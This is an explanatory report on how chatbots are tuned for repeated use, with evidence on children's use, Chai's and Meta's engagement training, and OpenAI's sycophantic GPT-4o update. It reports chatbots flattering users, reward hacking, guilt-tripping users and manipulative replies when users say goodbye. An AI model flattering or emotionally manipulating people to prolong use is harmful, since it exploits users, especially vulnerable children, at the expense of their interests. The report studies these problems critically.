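# Chatbots designed for repeated use and their effects on children's habits, attention, emotions and social development

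## The products children use and the claim about them

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language, by text or voice. Chatbots have existed for decades, but they became part of many children's lives only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Children now use three main kinds. An AI assistant is a chatbot that its maker markets mainly as a tool for tasks, information or learning, and ChatGPT is the best known. An AI companion is a chatbot that its maker markets mainly as a friend, partner, character or source of emotional support. On Character.AI, for instance, users talk with fictional characters and imitations of celebrities, or create their own characters. An AI toy is a physical toy that uses a language model to hold open-ended spoken conversations. One example is Gabbo, a plush toy from the company Curio.

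All of these products use a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. When a child sends a message, the model calculates the probability of each possible next fragment of text, and the software picks one of the likely ones, repeating the process until the reply is complete. Because the choice is partly random, the same question can get different answers, and even developers do not know in advance what a chatbot will reply, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature. The model normally keeps nothing from one reply to the next, so the app sends it the earlier part of the conversation with each new message. Many apps also store notes about the user, such as a dog's name or a quarrel with a sister, and insert them into later chats. A persona is also inserted text,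 usually hidden from the user, that gives the chatbot a name, a temperament and a way of speaking. A child who returns the next day therefore finds the same character, which can ask about the dog. Robb, in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, a slide presentation on companion apps, describes the long-term memory of one such app, Nomi, as creating the illusion of a relationship that deepens over time.

### A blurred boundary

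Assistants now have memory and personas, as companions do, and JCOTS notes that developers of all kinds of chatbot are working on giving their models an appealing character. The commission concluded that lawmakers gain little by treating companions as a separate class. Part of its evidence was a 2025 British survey of 13- to 17-year-olds, in which 79% had used a companion, but the one they preferred was ChatGPT, an assistant.

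Companion apps do differ from general-purpose chatbots. They more often include avatars, claims of human feeling and sexualised talk. In a test that simulated teenagers in a health crisis, they responded appropriately 22% of the time, compared with more than 80% for general-purpose chatbots. A child's choice of app therefore matters, but it is a poor predictor of how the child uses it.

### Who uses them, and how often

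The fullest data on which chatbots children use come from Australia. Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to machines*, surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in February and March 2026 for eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. They gave each child a list of apps and asked which they had ever used. Of these children, 78% had used an assistant, most often ChatGPT, and 8% had used a companion, most often Character.AI. In the four weeks before the survey, 65% had used an assistant and 4% had used a companion. Character.AI had closed open-ended chat to minors in November 2025, which may account for some of the gap between lifetime and recent companion use, but children who tried an app once and lost interest would produce the same pattern.

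Use rises with age. Among 10- to 12-year-olds, 64% had used an assistant and 6% a companion, compared with 87% and 10% of teenagers. Daily use was much less common, with 16% of all the children using an assistant or companion at least once a day. Of those who had ever tried one, 44% used it once a week or less and another 7% had stopped.

Half of the children who had used an assistant did so for at least one personal or social reason. That category is broad and includes advice about what to do in a situation (31% of assistant users) and about physical health (30%), so a question about a sore ankle would count. Fewer had talked with an assistant about their feelings or challenges (20%) or "hung out" with it to chat about their interests (15%). Social purposes such as role play and flirting were more common among children who used companions (43%) than among assistant users (28%), but the companion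 figure is based on only 77 children.

The survey has weaknesses that particularly affect the companion numbers. Its participants came from a panel of volunteers for online research, so not every Australian child could be selected, and weighting by age, region and income cannot fully correct for that. The children were reached through a parent and reported on themselves, and some may not have disclosed using companions. Only 43% of parents whose child had used a companion knew about it, compared with 85% for assistants.

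Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. In *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025), it reported that 64% said they used chatbots, and about three in ten did so daily. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reported their purposes from the same survey. The most common were finding information (57%) and schoolwork (54%), and 47% had used a chatbot for fun.

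Common Sense Media, an American advocacy group that rates media for families and wants no one under 18 to use companions, has run two surveys since then, both of which also included younger children. The higher figure comes from its *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), which surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March and found that 86% used AI in some form and 24% did so daily. But "AI" included writing aids such as Grammarly and the summaries that appear above search results, which a child can hardly avoid. The share who used chatbots was 67%.

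The group's autumn survey asked 1,211 children in the same age range about their free time. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), 77% of teenagers had used AI in their free time, and 47% did so at least weekly, compared with 26% of 9- to 12-year-olds. More than a third of nine-year-olds had tried a chatbot or companion, although the most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13. Children who had used AI the day before the survey spent about an hour on it, regardless of age.

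### Why estimates of companion use differ so much

The published figures on the use of AI companions seem to contradict one another. The survey report *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) found that 72% of 1,060 American teenagers had used an AI companion by spring 2025, with 52% using one at least a few times a month and 13% daily. The 72% figure is nine times the Australian share. Age explains little of the difference, since the share among Australian teenagers alone is only 10%. Nationality doesn't seem to explain it either, since JCOTS cites a Pew figure of 9% for American teenagers' use of Character.AI.

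Most of the gap comes from what the researchers asked. Herbert and colleagues asked about named apps and then sorted the apps by their marketing, so a girl who confides in ChatGPT every evening counts as using an assistant. Robb and Mann's definition would make her a companion user, because they described companions to respondents as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want" and added that using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could count. Klein (2025) reported in *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot* that Robb, who heads research at Common Sense Media, wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with the language models behind them, though he thought the true number was still likely to be large. In his own data, 46% of the teenagers said they used or viewed AI companions as a tool or program, which gives some ground for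 the doubt.

NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) cites a survey reported by the JED Foundation, a mental health organisation, in which 90% of 5,500 American students aged 9 to 17 had used a chatbot. This result widens the range of estimates. The table compares the measures, from the narrowest to the widest.

| What the researchers counted | Whom they asked | Share | Source |
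|---|---|---|---|
| Ever used an app from the companion category | Australians, 10–17 | 8% | Herbert and colleagues |
| Use Character.AI | Americans, 13–17 | 9% | Pew figure in JCOTS |
| Ever got emotional support or advice from a chatbot | Americans, 13–17 | 12% | McClain and colleagues |
| Ever had a casual conversation with a chatbot | Americans, 13–17 | 16% | McClain and colleagues |
| Use companions for social interaction or relationships | Americans, 13–17 | 33% | Robb and Mann |
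| Ever used an assistant for a personal or social reason | Australians, 10–17 | about 39% (half of 78%) | Herbert and colleagues |
| Use chatbots for schoolwork and also as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed | American students, 9–17 | nearly two thirds | JED figure in NPR |
| Ever used a companion, including an assistant in that role | Americans, 13–17 | 72% | Robb and Mann |

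This evidence suggests that roughly one teenager in ten has used an app that its maker markets as a companion. The share who have used any chatbot for company, support or role play is larger but much less certain, probably between one in eight and one in three. JED's figure is higher, possibly because its wording covers use at stressful moments. For example, one 15-year-old told NPR that he was anxious and kept asking ChatGPT whether his grades would survive a chemistry test, which is quite different from treating the chatbot as a friend.

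### What is still developing

None of these surveys included children under nine. The figures therefore leave out the youngest users of AI toys, the children who differ most from the adults researchers have usually tested chatbots with.

In early childhood, from about three to five, children find it hard to stop an enjoyable activity unless an adult steps in. They are also just learning that other people have their own thoughts and beliefs. Psychologists test this with a story in which someone moves a toy while its owner is out of the room. Most children under four expect the owner to look in the new place, but by about five most understand that the owner still believes the toy is in the old one. Parents still matter more than playmates at this age.

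During middle childhood, from about six to eleven, children's self-control improves enough for them to follow a rule without constant reminders. They come to see that people can hide their feelings, or say something kind for a reason of their own. Friendships begin to depend on trust, and children compare themselves more with their classmates.

Adolescents become more sensitive to acceptance and rejection by peers and are strongly drawn to rewards. Their prefrontal cortex, which supports impulse control and emotional regulation, keeps maturing into their twenties. JCOTS infers from this that chatbots may pose different and perhaps greater risks to minors than to adults. The inference is plausible, but it is based on general knowledge of development, and the commission describes the direct evidence on minors and chatbots as limited. Age is also only a rough marker of maturity, since two 14-year-olds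 can differ widely.

### The claim in five premises

The usual worry about these products is that companies build chatbots to keep children coming back, and that this harms the children. This claim contains five premises.

1. Companies tune some of these products for repeated use.
2. The tuning works, so that children stay longer or return more often than they otherwise would.
3. In children, this use becomes habitual or dependent.
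4. Such use changes children's attention, feelings or social skills.
5. The design is responsible for the change, and not only the kind of child whom the product attracts.

Evidence for one premise does not establish the next. A company can train a model to hold users' attention and fail, and children can return daily to a product that nobody tuned to hold their attention, because they have homework every day. Intent matters less than the usual wording implies. JCOTS points out that a design feature can do unintended harm, so evidence of dependence would be serious even if no company had sought it.

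The usage surveys offer only weak and mixed evidence about dependence. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 20% of the children who used AI, and 42% of daily users, said that a month without it would be very or somewhat hard. Those answers cover search summaries as well as chatbots, and "hard" may mean no more than inconvenient. In the autumn survey, only 11% of teenage users enjoyed AI "a lot". When asked for the one platform they could not live without, 4% of respondents chose ChatGPT, while 66% of the 9- to 12-year-olds and 32% of the teenagers chose YouTube. This suggests that young people regard AI more like a search engine than a friend, but averages like these could hide a small group of heavily attached users.

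Surveys are least able to settle the last premise, about responsibility. In the Australian sample, 17% of children with a diagnosed mental health condition had used a companion, against 7% of children without a disability or diagnosis. Among teenagers who were gay, bisexual, otherwise sexually diverse or unsure of their sexuality, the share was 27%, against 8% of heterosexual teenagers, though the first group numbered only 96. If companion users later turn out to be lonelier or more anxious than their classmates, some of that difference may well have existed before they opened the app. An app might also make an existing difficulty worse, in which case both the child's earlier difficulty and the app's design would be part of the explanation. Telling these possibilities apart takes studies that follow the same children over time, or experiments that change the product and randomly assign who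 uses it. Children who were already in distress need help whatever the cause, but redesigning a chatbot will do little for them if the chatbot did not cause their distress.

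## How a chatbot is tuned to be used more

Engagement optimisation means choosing or training a product's behaviour by how long people use it or how often they return. A chatbot company can do this in three ways. It can train the model directly on engagement signals, such as whether the user wrote back. It can train the model on user approval, such as thumbs-up clicks, which may or may not lead to longer use. Or it can build several versions by any method, give each to a random group of users, and release the version whose users returned most often. Only the first method needs an explicit engagement objective in training. A company that uses either of the other two can still end up with a chatbot that holds people's attention, and can truthfully say that it never trained the chatbot to do so.

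### Chai's experiments

Chai Research, whose app offers characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures, published an early and unusually open account of training a chatbot directly to be used more. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) set out to make people stay longer and come back. Their chatbot ran on GPT-J, a small early language model, which they had trained further on novels because training it on ordinary dialogue made it bland. Newer models have long surpassed GPT-J, but Meta has since used several of the same steps.

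The team measured success in two ways. Mean conversation length is the average number of messages that users send per conversation:

mean conversation length = total user messages ÷ number of conversations

Three conversations with 4, 6 and 20 user messages have a mean length of 10. Day-30 retention is the share of new users who chat on the thirtieth day after their first conversation:

day-30 retention = new users who chat on day 30 ÷ all new users in the group

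If 10,000 people try an app and 800 chat on day 30, its day-30 retention is 8%. Companies often care most about retention, but this figure takes a month to collect. The team therefore used conversation length as a quick first test and ran the month-long test only on promising versions.

Next the team needed many replies labelled as engaging or not. Paying people to label them would have been slow, so the team took the labels from what users did. A reply got a 1 if the user sent at least K more messages after it, and a 0 otherwise. A second kind of label gave a reply a 1 if the user didn't press the button that replaces a disliked reply. The team also combined the two. The table shows the labels for an imaginary five-turn conversation in which the user replaced the second reply and stopped writing after the fifth.

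| Chatbot's reply | User messages after it | Label, K = 1 | Label, K = 2 | Label, not replaced | Label, K = 2 and not replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

These labels are crude. When K is 1, the fifth reply gets a 0 even if the user left because it had answered her question or because her mother called her to dinner. The third reply gets a 1 even if she wrote back in irritation. The method depends on these errors averaging out over millions of conversations.

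With these labels the team trained a reward model, a second and much smaller language model that scores replies. Its input is the recent conversation and a candidate reply, and its score R is the estimated probability that the reply would earn a 1:

R(reply) = P(label = 1, given the reply and the conversation so far)

When a user writes, the chatbot drafts N different replies, the reward model scores each, and the app shows only the one with the highest score. The team usually set N to 4. If the four drafts score 0.61, 0.74, 0.58 and 0.70, the user sees the second. All the tuning happens in this filter, and the chatbot itself stays the same. Such a filter can disfavour goodbyes without anyone writing a rule against them. If a tired user mentions that it is late, the filter would tend to pick a question about her day over "Sleep well", because the question invites an answer.

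Each tenfold increase in labelled replies, from 62,000 to 24 million, added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length. With all 24 million, conversations were about 50% longer than without the filter, although roughly 14 points of that gain came from changing how much of the conversation the reward model received. Making the reward model ten times larger added only about 5 points. An app that already has many users therefore has an advantage in this kind of tuning, because their ordinary chats supply the labels for free.

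In their abstract, Irvine and colleagues report gains of up to 70% in conversation length and more than 30% in retention. But the largest increase in conversation length in their detailed results is 54%, and about 17 points of that came from switching to a differently trained chatbot. The retention figure comes from a month-long test that compared three reward models with no reward model, using groups of at least 10,000 new users.

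| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not replace the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The filter that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the order of the two best filters is uncertain, but predicting only whether users would keep writing clearly did worse than using the combined label. A plausible explanation is that people return to a chatbot that seldom annoys them, however long each conversation lasts.

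All these gains are relative. In the invented example above, a 30% rise would take retention from 8% to 10.4%, or 240 more people out of 10,000. The averages also leave out the heaviest use, because the team counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. A few enormous conversations can make an average unstable. Half of the conversations on the app had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% ran past 500. The experiments are good evidence that tuning can increase use, but they include no measure of users' wellbeing and no breakdown by age.

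### Meta's characters

Most companies publish little about how they tune chatbots to be used more, but Meta has described its methods in some detail. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta says it optimised these models "directly for product engagement metrics". One metric, breadth, is roughly the share of days in a test week on which the average user was active. The other, depth, is the average amount of engagement among users who were active at all, so it rises when each of them chats more.

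No training method can work directly on a fact like "this user came back on Thursday", so Meta's team also trained reward models as a substitute. The main one was trained on comparisons in which trained annotators chose the more engaging of two replies. Others predicted what users would do, including whether they would write again within ten minutes, which is close to Chai's label with K = 1. The team used that prediction only to help choose examples for the chatbot to imitate.

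The model then went through reinforcement learning, in which it writes replies, the main reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Unlike Chai's filter, this changes the chatbot itself. Finally, the team gave the new version to a random share of users, typically 10%, and compared them for a week with a similar group using the old version.

Seven of the eight versions that Meta tested after the public launch in July 2024 raised engagement, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. The eighth reduced depth by 2.9%, even though the reward model scored its replies above its predecessor's about 71% of the time, an unusually high rate. The chatbot had learned to produce replies that scored well without appealing to people, which researchers call reward hacking. Its emoji use had also risen sharply. Afterwards the team treated a very high score from the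 reward model as a warning.

Some of Meta's gains probably came from a better product. Over the 15 versions, refusals of harmless requests in users' conversations fell from more than 20% to under 5%, and the characters lectured people less. But the model also became worse at maths. The last version before the launch solved 50.5% of the problems in a standard test, compared with 68.0% for the model it started from. Each comparison lasted only a week, too short to show whether anyone formed a lasting habit.

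### Training on approval

Training a model to please people is different from training it to keep them talking, as an earlier experiment at Meta shows. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of the Meta AI assistant to earn more of the heart reactions that users can attach to a reply. Users give a heart to only about one reply in a thousand. The team chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The hearts may not be the cause, since people who like a product from the start may both give more hearts and keep using it.

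The team trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight hearts had relative to helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on hearts raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7% and lowered the model's helpfulness score by 4%. A larger weight raised the rate by 28% and lowered the score by 16%. The model's tone also became more cheerful. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, and with the larger weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. People tend to leave a heart when a chat is ending, so training on hearts taught the model to end chats, sometimes by saying goodbye repeatedly to someone who had not finished.

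The tuning also discouraged refusals, because users rarely reward them, even when refusing is right, such as when a 12-year-old asks for a crash diet. Han and colleagues used the separate safety score to limit this effect, but that score fell somewhat in both versions.

Training a chatbot on user approval can also produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Users click thumbs-up when they first read a reply, when praise is pleasant and they may not have noticed any mistakes. A reward model trained on these clicks will give flattering replies slightly higher scores, and many rounds of reinforcement learning can turn that slight preference into a strong one. Nie and colleagues found that users also often clicked thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where compliments and good wishes are common, so a model trained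 on the clicks learned to score compliments highly. Partly for this reason, they kept predictions of thumbs-up clicks out of reinforcement learning.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of feedback making a chatbot sycophantic is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released to all users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user jokingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On the night of 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

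OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update had combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked useful alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

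OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It trusted the users' response over the testers', and later said this was the wrong call.

For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and tested a handful on users. Four employees said that users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH went too far in prolonging conversations and praising users, but OpenAI released it anyway.

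OpenAI therefore both trained the model on users' approval and chose a version by its results among users. It is less certain how much the return rate influenced that choice. OpenAI cites "positive signals" from users without saying which ones, though it lists usage patterns among the things its trials measure. The company also has not published a test that removes one change at a time, which would show how much of the flattery came from training on clicks and whether the flattery brought people back.

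OpenAI had relied on user preferences before HH. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), reported that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily this way were hardly better at science or reasoning, but people liked them. Engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that too much of it could make the model unsafe. The rollback removed only the latest update and restored a version from March, but Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic.

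OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials looked good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and favour long-term satisfaction over momentary reactions. In August it replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 as the default model. Some users complained that the new model was cold and that they had lost a friend.

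### Commercial pressure and stated policies

The complaints mattered because OpenAI needs people to keep using ChatGPT. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company began tracking how often people used it in early 2023, despite some internal scepticism, and by April 2025 the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. That October Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December Altman declared a "code red" and, as Fortune (2025) reported, put off other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT had missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that the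 loss of subscribers remained a problem.

How a company earns money affects what kind of use it wants. A flat subscription brings in the same amount however many messages the subscriber sends, and every reply adds to the company's computing costs, so the company gains most from people who renew. Advertising gives a company more reason to want users to spend more time chatting. A daily limit on free messages creates a different incentive, because users who reach it and want to continue have a reason to pay. Chai allowed non-paying users 70 messages a day, and many used them all in one conversation.

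OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". A spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company wants to help users reach their goals, and that it watches whether they return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. Some of its design choices discourage longer use. ChatGPT now suggests breaks during long sessions. In May 2026 OpenAI said that a new default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, would leave out unnecessary follow-up questions when people ask for casual advice, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, three years before OpenAI added one to its release process. Such a test can catch a flattering model, but it would miss one that held people's attention in other ways, such as ending every reply with a question.

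### Whether more use means worse for the user

Return rates partly reflect usefulness, since homework alone can bring a child back every day, and people also return to pastimes that nobody worries about. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned one group to talk with a companion chatbot every day and another to play word games. Four weeks after the study ended, 62% of the word-game group said they had kept playing, while 22% of the chatbot group said they had kept chatting. Few people would conclude from this that the word games were more harmful. The result also doesn't show that companion chatbots are harmless, since each group had only 65 people at that point, and people given a chatbot for a study may be less drawn to it than those who seek one out.

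HH is a counterexample to OpenAI's view that return rates are a sign of benefit. Employees said more people came back to it each day, but OpenAI itself judged that it was worse for them. A single case can show that return rates are an unreliable sign of benefit, but not how often they are wrong.

Some of the content associated with long conversations is also worrying in itself. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chats of a group that included some very heavy users, with tens of thousands of messages in a few months. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Romance may have prolonged the chats, or people already inclined to talk for longer may have been more likely to turn romantic. A reward model trained on conversation length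 would favour such messages in both cases, because it learns only which messages tend to be followed by more conversation.

In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use caused those outcomes, because some of these people may have been struggling already. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 439 people twice and found that those who used chatbots intensively at first tended to do so later as well. Continued use alone isn't evidence of harm, since people also keep using tools they find useful. But the survey also measured wellbeing, and found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing.

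A company can't tell from its usage logs whether people endorse or regret the time they spend with a chatbot, so it would have to collect other data. The simplest method would be to pick sessions at random and ask users the next day whether they were glad of the time or wished they had stopped sooner. Asking users beforehand how long they mean to stay would show how often they overrun, and whether a new version makes them overrun more. If people who can switch off follow-up questions do so and leave them off, the questions were probably prolonging chats they would rather have ended. A company could also invite volunteers to give up the chatbot for two weeks and then ask whether they want it back. This could distinguish people who missed a useful tool from people who were relieved to be rid of it, even though their usage logs might look identical.

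Users' endorsement of a chatbot is limited evidence that using it is good for them. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI scheduled GPT-4o's retirement for 13 February 2026, about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used the model every day. Some protested, and one wrote that only GPT-4o had made them feel loved. These people plainly endorsed their use, but judging whether it was good for them would take information about their sleep, their mood and the other people in their lives.

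A five-year-old cannot say much about whether she should have stopped using a chatbot, and a teenager may defend a habit that makes him lose sleep. Researchers would therefore need to combine children's own answers with sleep records and reports from parents and teachers. They would also need to look at the heaviest users separately. Companies can already run a proper experiment, because they routinely give different versions to random groups. It would be hard to justify assigning children to a version that might keep them using it longer, but a company could remove the engagement tuning for a random group of young users, with their parents' consent, and see after a few months whether they slept more, saw more of their friends and liked the product any less.

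## What chatbots say and do to bring users back

Children encounter the results of this tuning in a chatbot's messages, which may include an affectionate tone, a remembered detail or a plea not to leave, and in app features such as notifications, relationship levels and daily rewards. Researchers have found all of these techniques in products on the market. There is much less evidence that they change what people do, and most of it comes from adults.

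### An affectionate tone

Relational style is chatbot language that claims feelings, closeness or commitment, such as "I am here for you". Chatbots other than companions also use it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had a language model score the replies of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average score rose by about one point a year.

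*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) examines how young people respond to this style. In the study, 284 American children aged 11 to 15 and one parent of each child read two short transcripts in random order. In both, a student complains that classmates ignored his or her ideas for a group project, and the chatbot encourages the student to talk to them. The relational chatbot writes that it cares and is proud of the student, and adds, "I've got your back". The transparent chatbot points out that AI has no feelings and refers to what many students experience. The adolescents then rated each chatbot from 1 to 5.

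| What the adolescents rated | Relational | Transparent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeability | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 |
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |

All the differences except the one in helpfulness were statistically significant. The ratings only weakly support Kim and colleagues' conclusion that adolescents found the two styles similarly helpful, because the gap in helpfulness was larger than the gap in trust. Boys rated the relational chatbot higher than girls did on all five measures, but both rated the transparent one similarly.

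Most of the adolescents (67%) said they would rather use the relational chatbot, while 14% chose the transparent one and 19% thought them equally good. These percentages exclude 31 adolescents who wanted neither or were unsure. With them included, about 60% preferred the relational chatbot. Among parents, 53% preferred the relational chatbot for their child and 29% preferred the transparent one, about twice the share of adolescents who chose it.

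According to their parents, adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot tended to have poorer family relationships than the other adolescents, and poorer friendships than those who liked both chatbots equally. These adolescents also reported more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the transparent chatbot, with a gap in anxiety of 6.4 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. Depressive symptoms didn't differ clearly. Only about 35 adolescents preferred the transparent chatbot, so these comparisons depend on a small group. The pattern fits social compensation, which means turning to technology to meet social needs that are unmet offline, but the study can't show whether chatbots help or harm the adolescents they appeal to most.

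Participants only read conversations, so the study measured how much they liked each style, not whether they would keep using the chatbot. Besides being honest about not having feelings, the transparent chatbot called itself "AI" in the third person and sounded rather impersonal. A warm chatbot that was open about being a program might have done as well as the relational one.

A chatbot's warmth can also become less appealing over time. Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal calculations to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, and randomly assigned people to them. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Moderately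 warm versions did better than the warmest. Yet people who had talked to warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average, and this gap widened over the month. People can therefore enjoy a style less over time while becoming more reluctant to lose it. Because the sessions were scheduled, attendance was a poor guide to whether people would have come back unprompted.

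### Remembered details

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), 16 people described romantic relationships with chatbots that began when they were between 18 and 25. Most also shared excerpts from their chats. One woman said her companion would suddenly mention a small thing she had told it days or weeks earlier, which made her feel it cared about her. Another, who used Replika, grew fonder of her companion as it adapted to her, until it "became more than a tool". These are the memories of a few volunteers. None was a minor, and some had already posted publicly about their experiences.

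The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives a reason for caution about such accounts. The chatbot could draw on earlier conversations with some participants but not with others, and this made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. Memory may matter more in relationships that last longer than a month, or to people who chose their own companion. Or users may credit memory with a closeness that comes mostly from the chatbot's tone.

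Companies can charge for a chatbot's memory. In November 2025, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues followed a script as a new user of five popular companion apps and recorded what appeared (*Playing Games with My Heart*, 2026). Paradot announced that the character was forming memories, but when the researchers tapped to see them, they got an offer to upgrade. Replika displayed a diary of what the character had supposedly done and thought while the user was away, which gives a returning user something new to read and ask about.

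### Questions and unprompted messages

Several people Chen and Hiniker interviewed said their companions ended every turn with a question. A 19-year-old man told his chatbot he felt low, talked it over and said he felt better. The conversation could have ended there, but the chatbot asked whether the feeling was "a soft warmth, or just relief" and added that it had all the time in the world for him. When another man left for school, his chatbot told him it wanted to hear that night how his day had gone. A request like this gives the user a reason to come back at a particular time. In its experiments, Chai found that choosing replies that users were likely to answer made conversations longer, but it didn't measure the effect of questions separately.

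Some companion chatbots also prompted users to care for them. When a student wrote that he was tired of studying, his companion said it was worried he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He asked what had made it concerned, and the conversation shifted from his tiredness to the chatbot's supposed feelings.

Apps can also use notifications to reach users who have closed them. Linky sent Rauh and colleagues dozens a day, most of them sexually suggestive, and turning them off meant changing at least four settings on two screens. Linky and Paradot rewarded users with in-app currency for allowing notifications. A 21-year-old Character.AI user told Chen and Hiniker that she received notifications while visiting her boyfriend, including one asking why she was "with a person and not me right now".

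Neither study measured whether such messages brought people back, which would require a comparison with similar users who received none. But the interviews show that a message can affect even someone who recognises its purpose. One woman knew that her companion's unprompted messages were partly the platform's way of getting her to chat, yet she still came to feel that the companion might need company more than she did.

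### Appeals at the moment of leaving

People often say goodbye to chatbots, although they could just close the app. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations across three datasets. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, partly because these contain more messages in which a word like "bye" can occur. A goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, and the chatbot can still respond before they do.

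The researchers then tested how six companion apps respond to goodbyes. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with a character, and then the researchers sent a goodbye from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times per app, or 1,200 times in total. No person was trying to leave, although the researchers call the farewells real. Two of the researchers sorted the replies and agreed almost every time.

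In five of the apps, 37% of the replies (374 of 1,000) were manipulative by the study's definition. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies, and including it lowers the overall share to 31%. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them, but its purpose and business model both differ from those of the other apps, and one app isn't enough to tell which difference matters.

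The six tactics De Freitas and colleagues identified vary a good deal in severity. A polite host might also say "You're leaving already?", but few would grab a guest by the arm. The 37% figure therefore includes some fairly mild replies.

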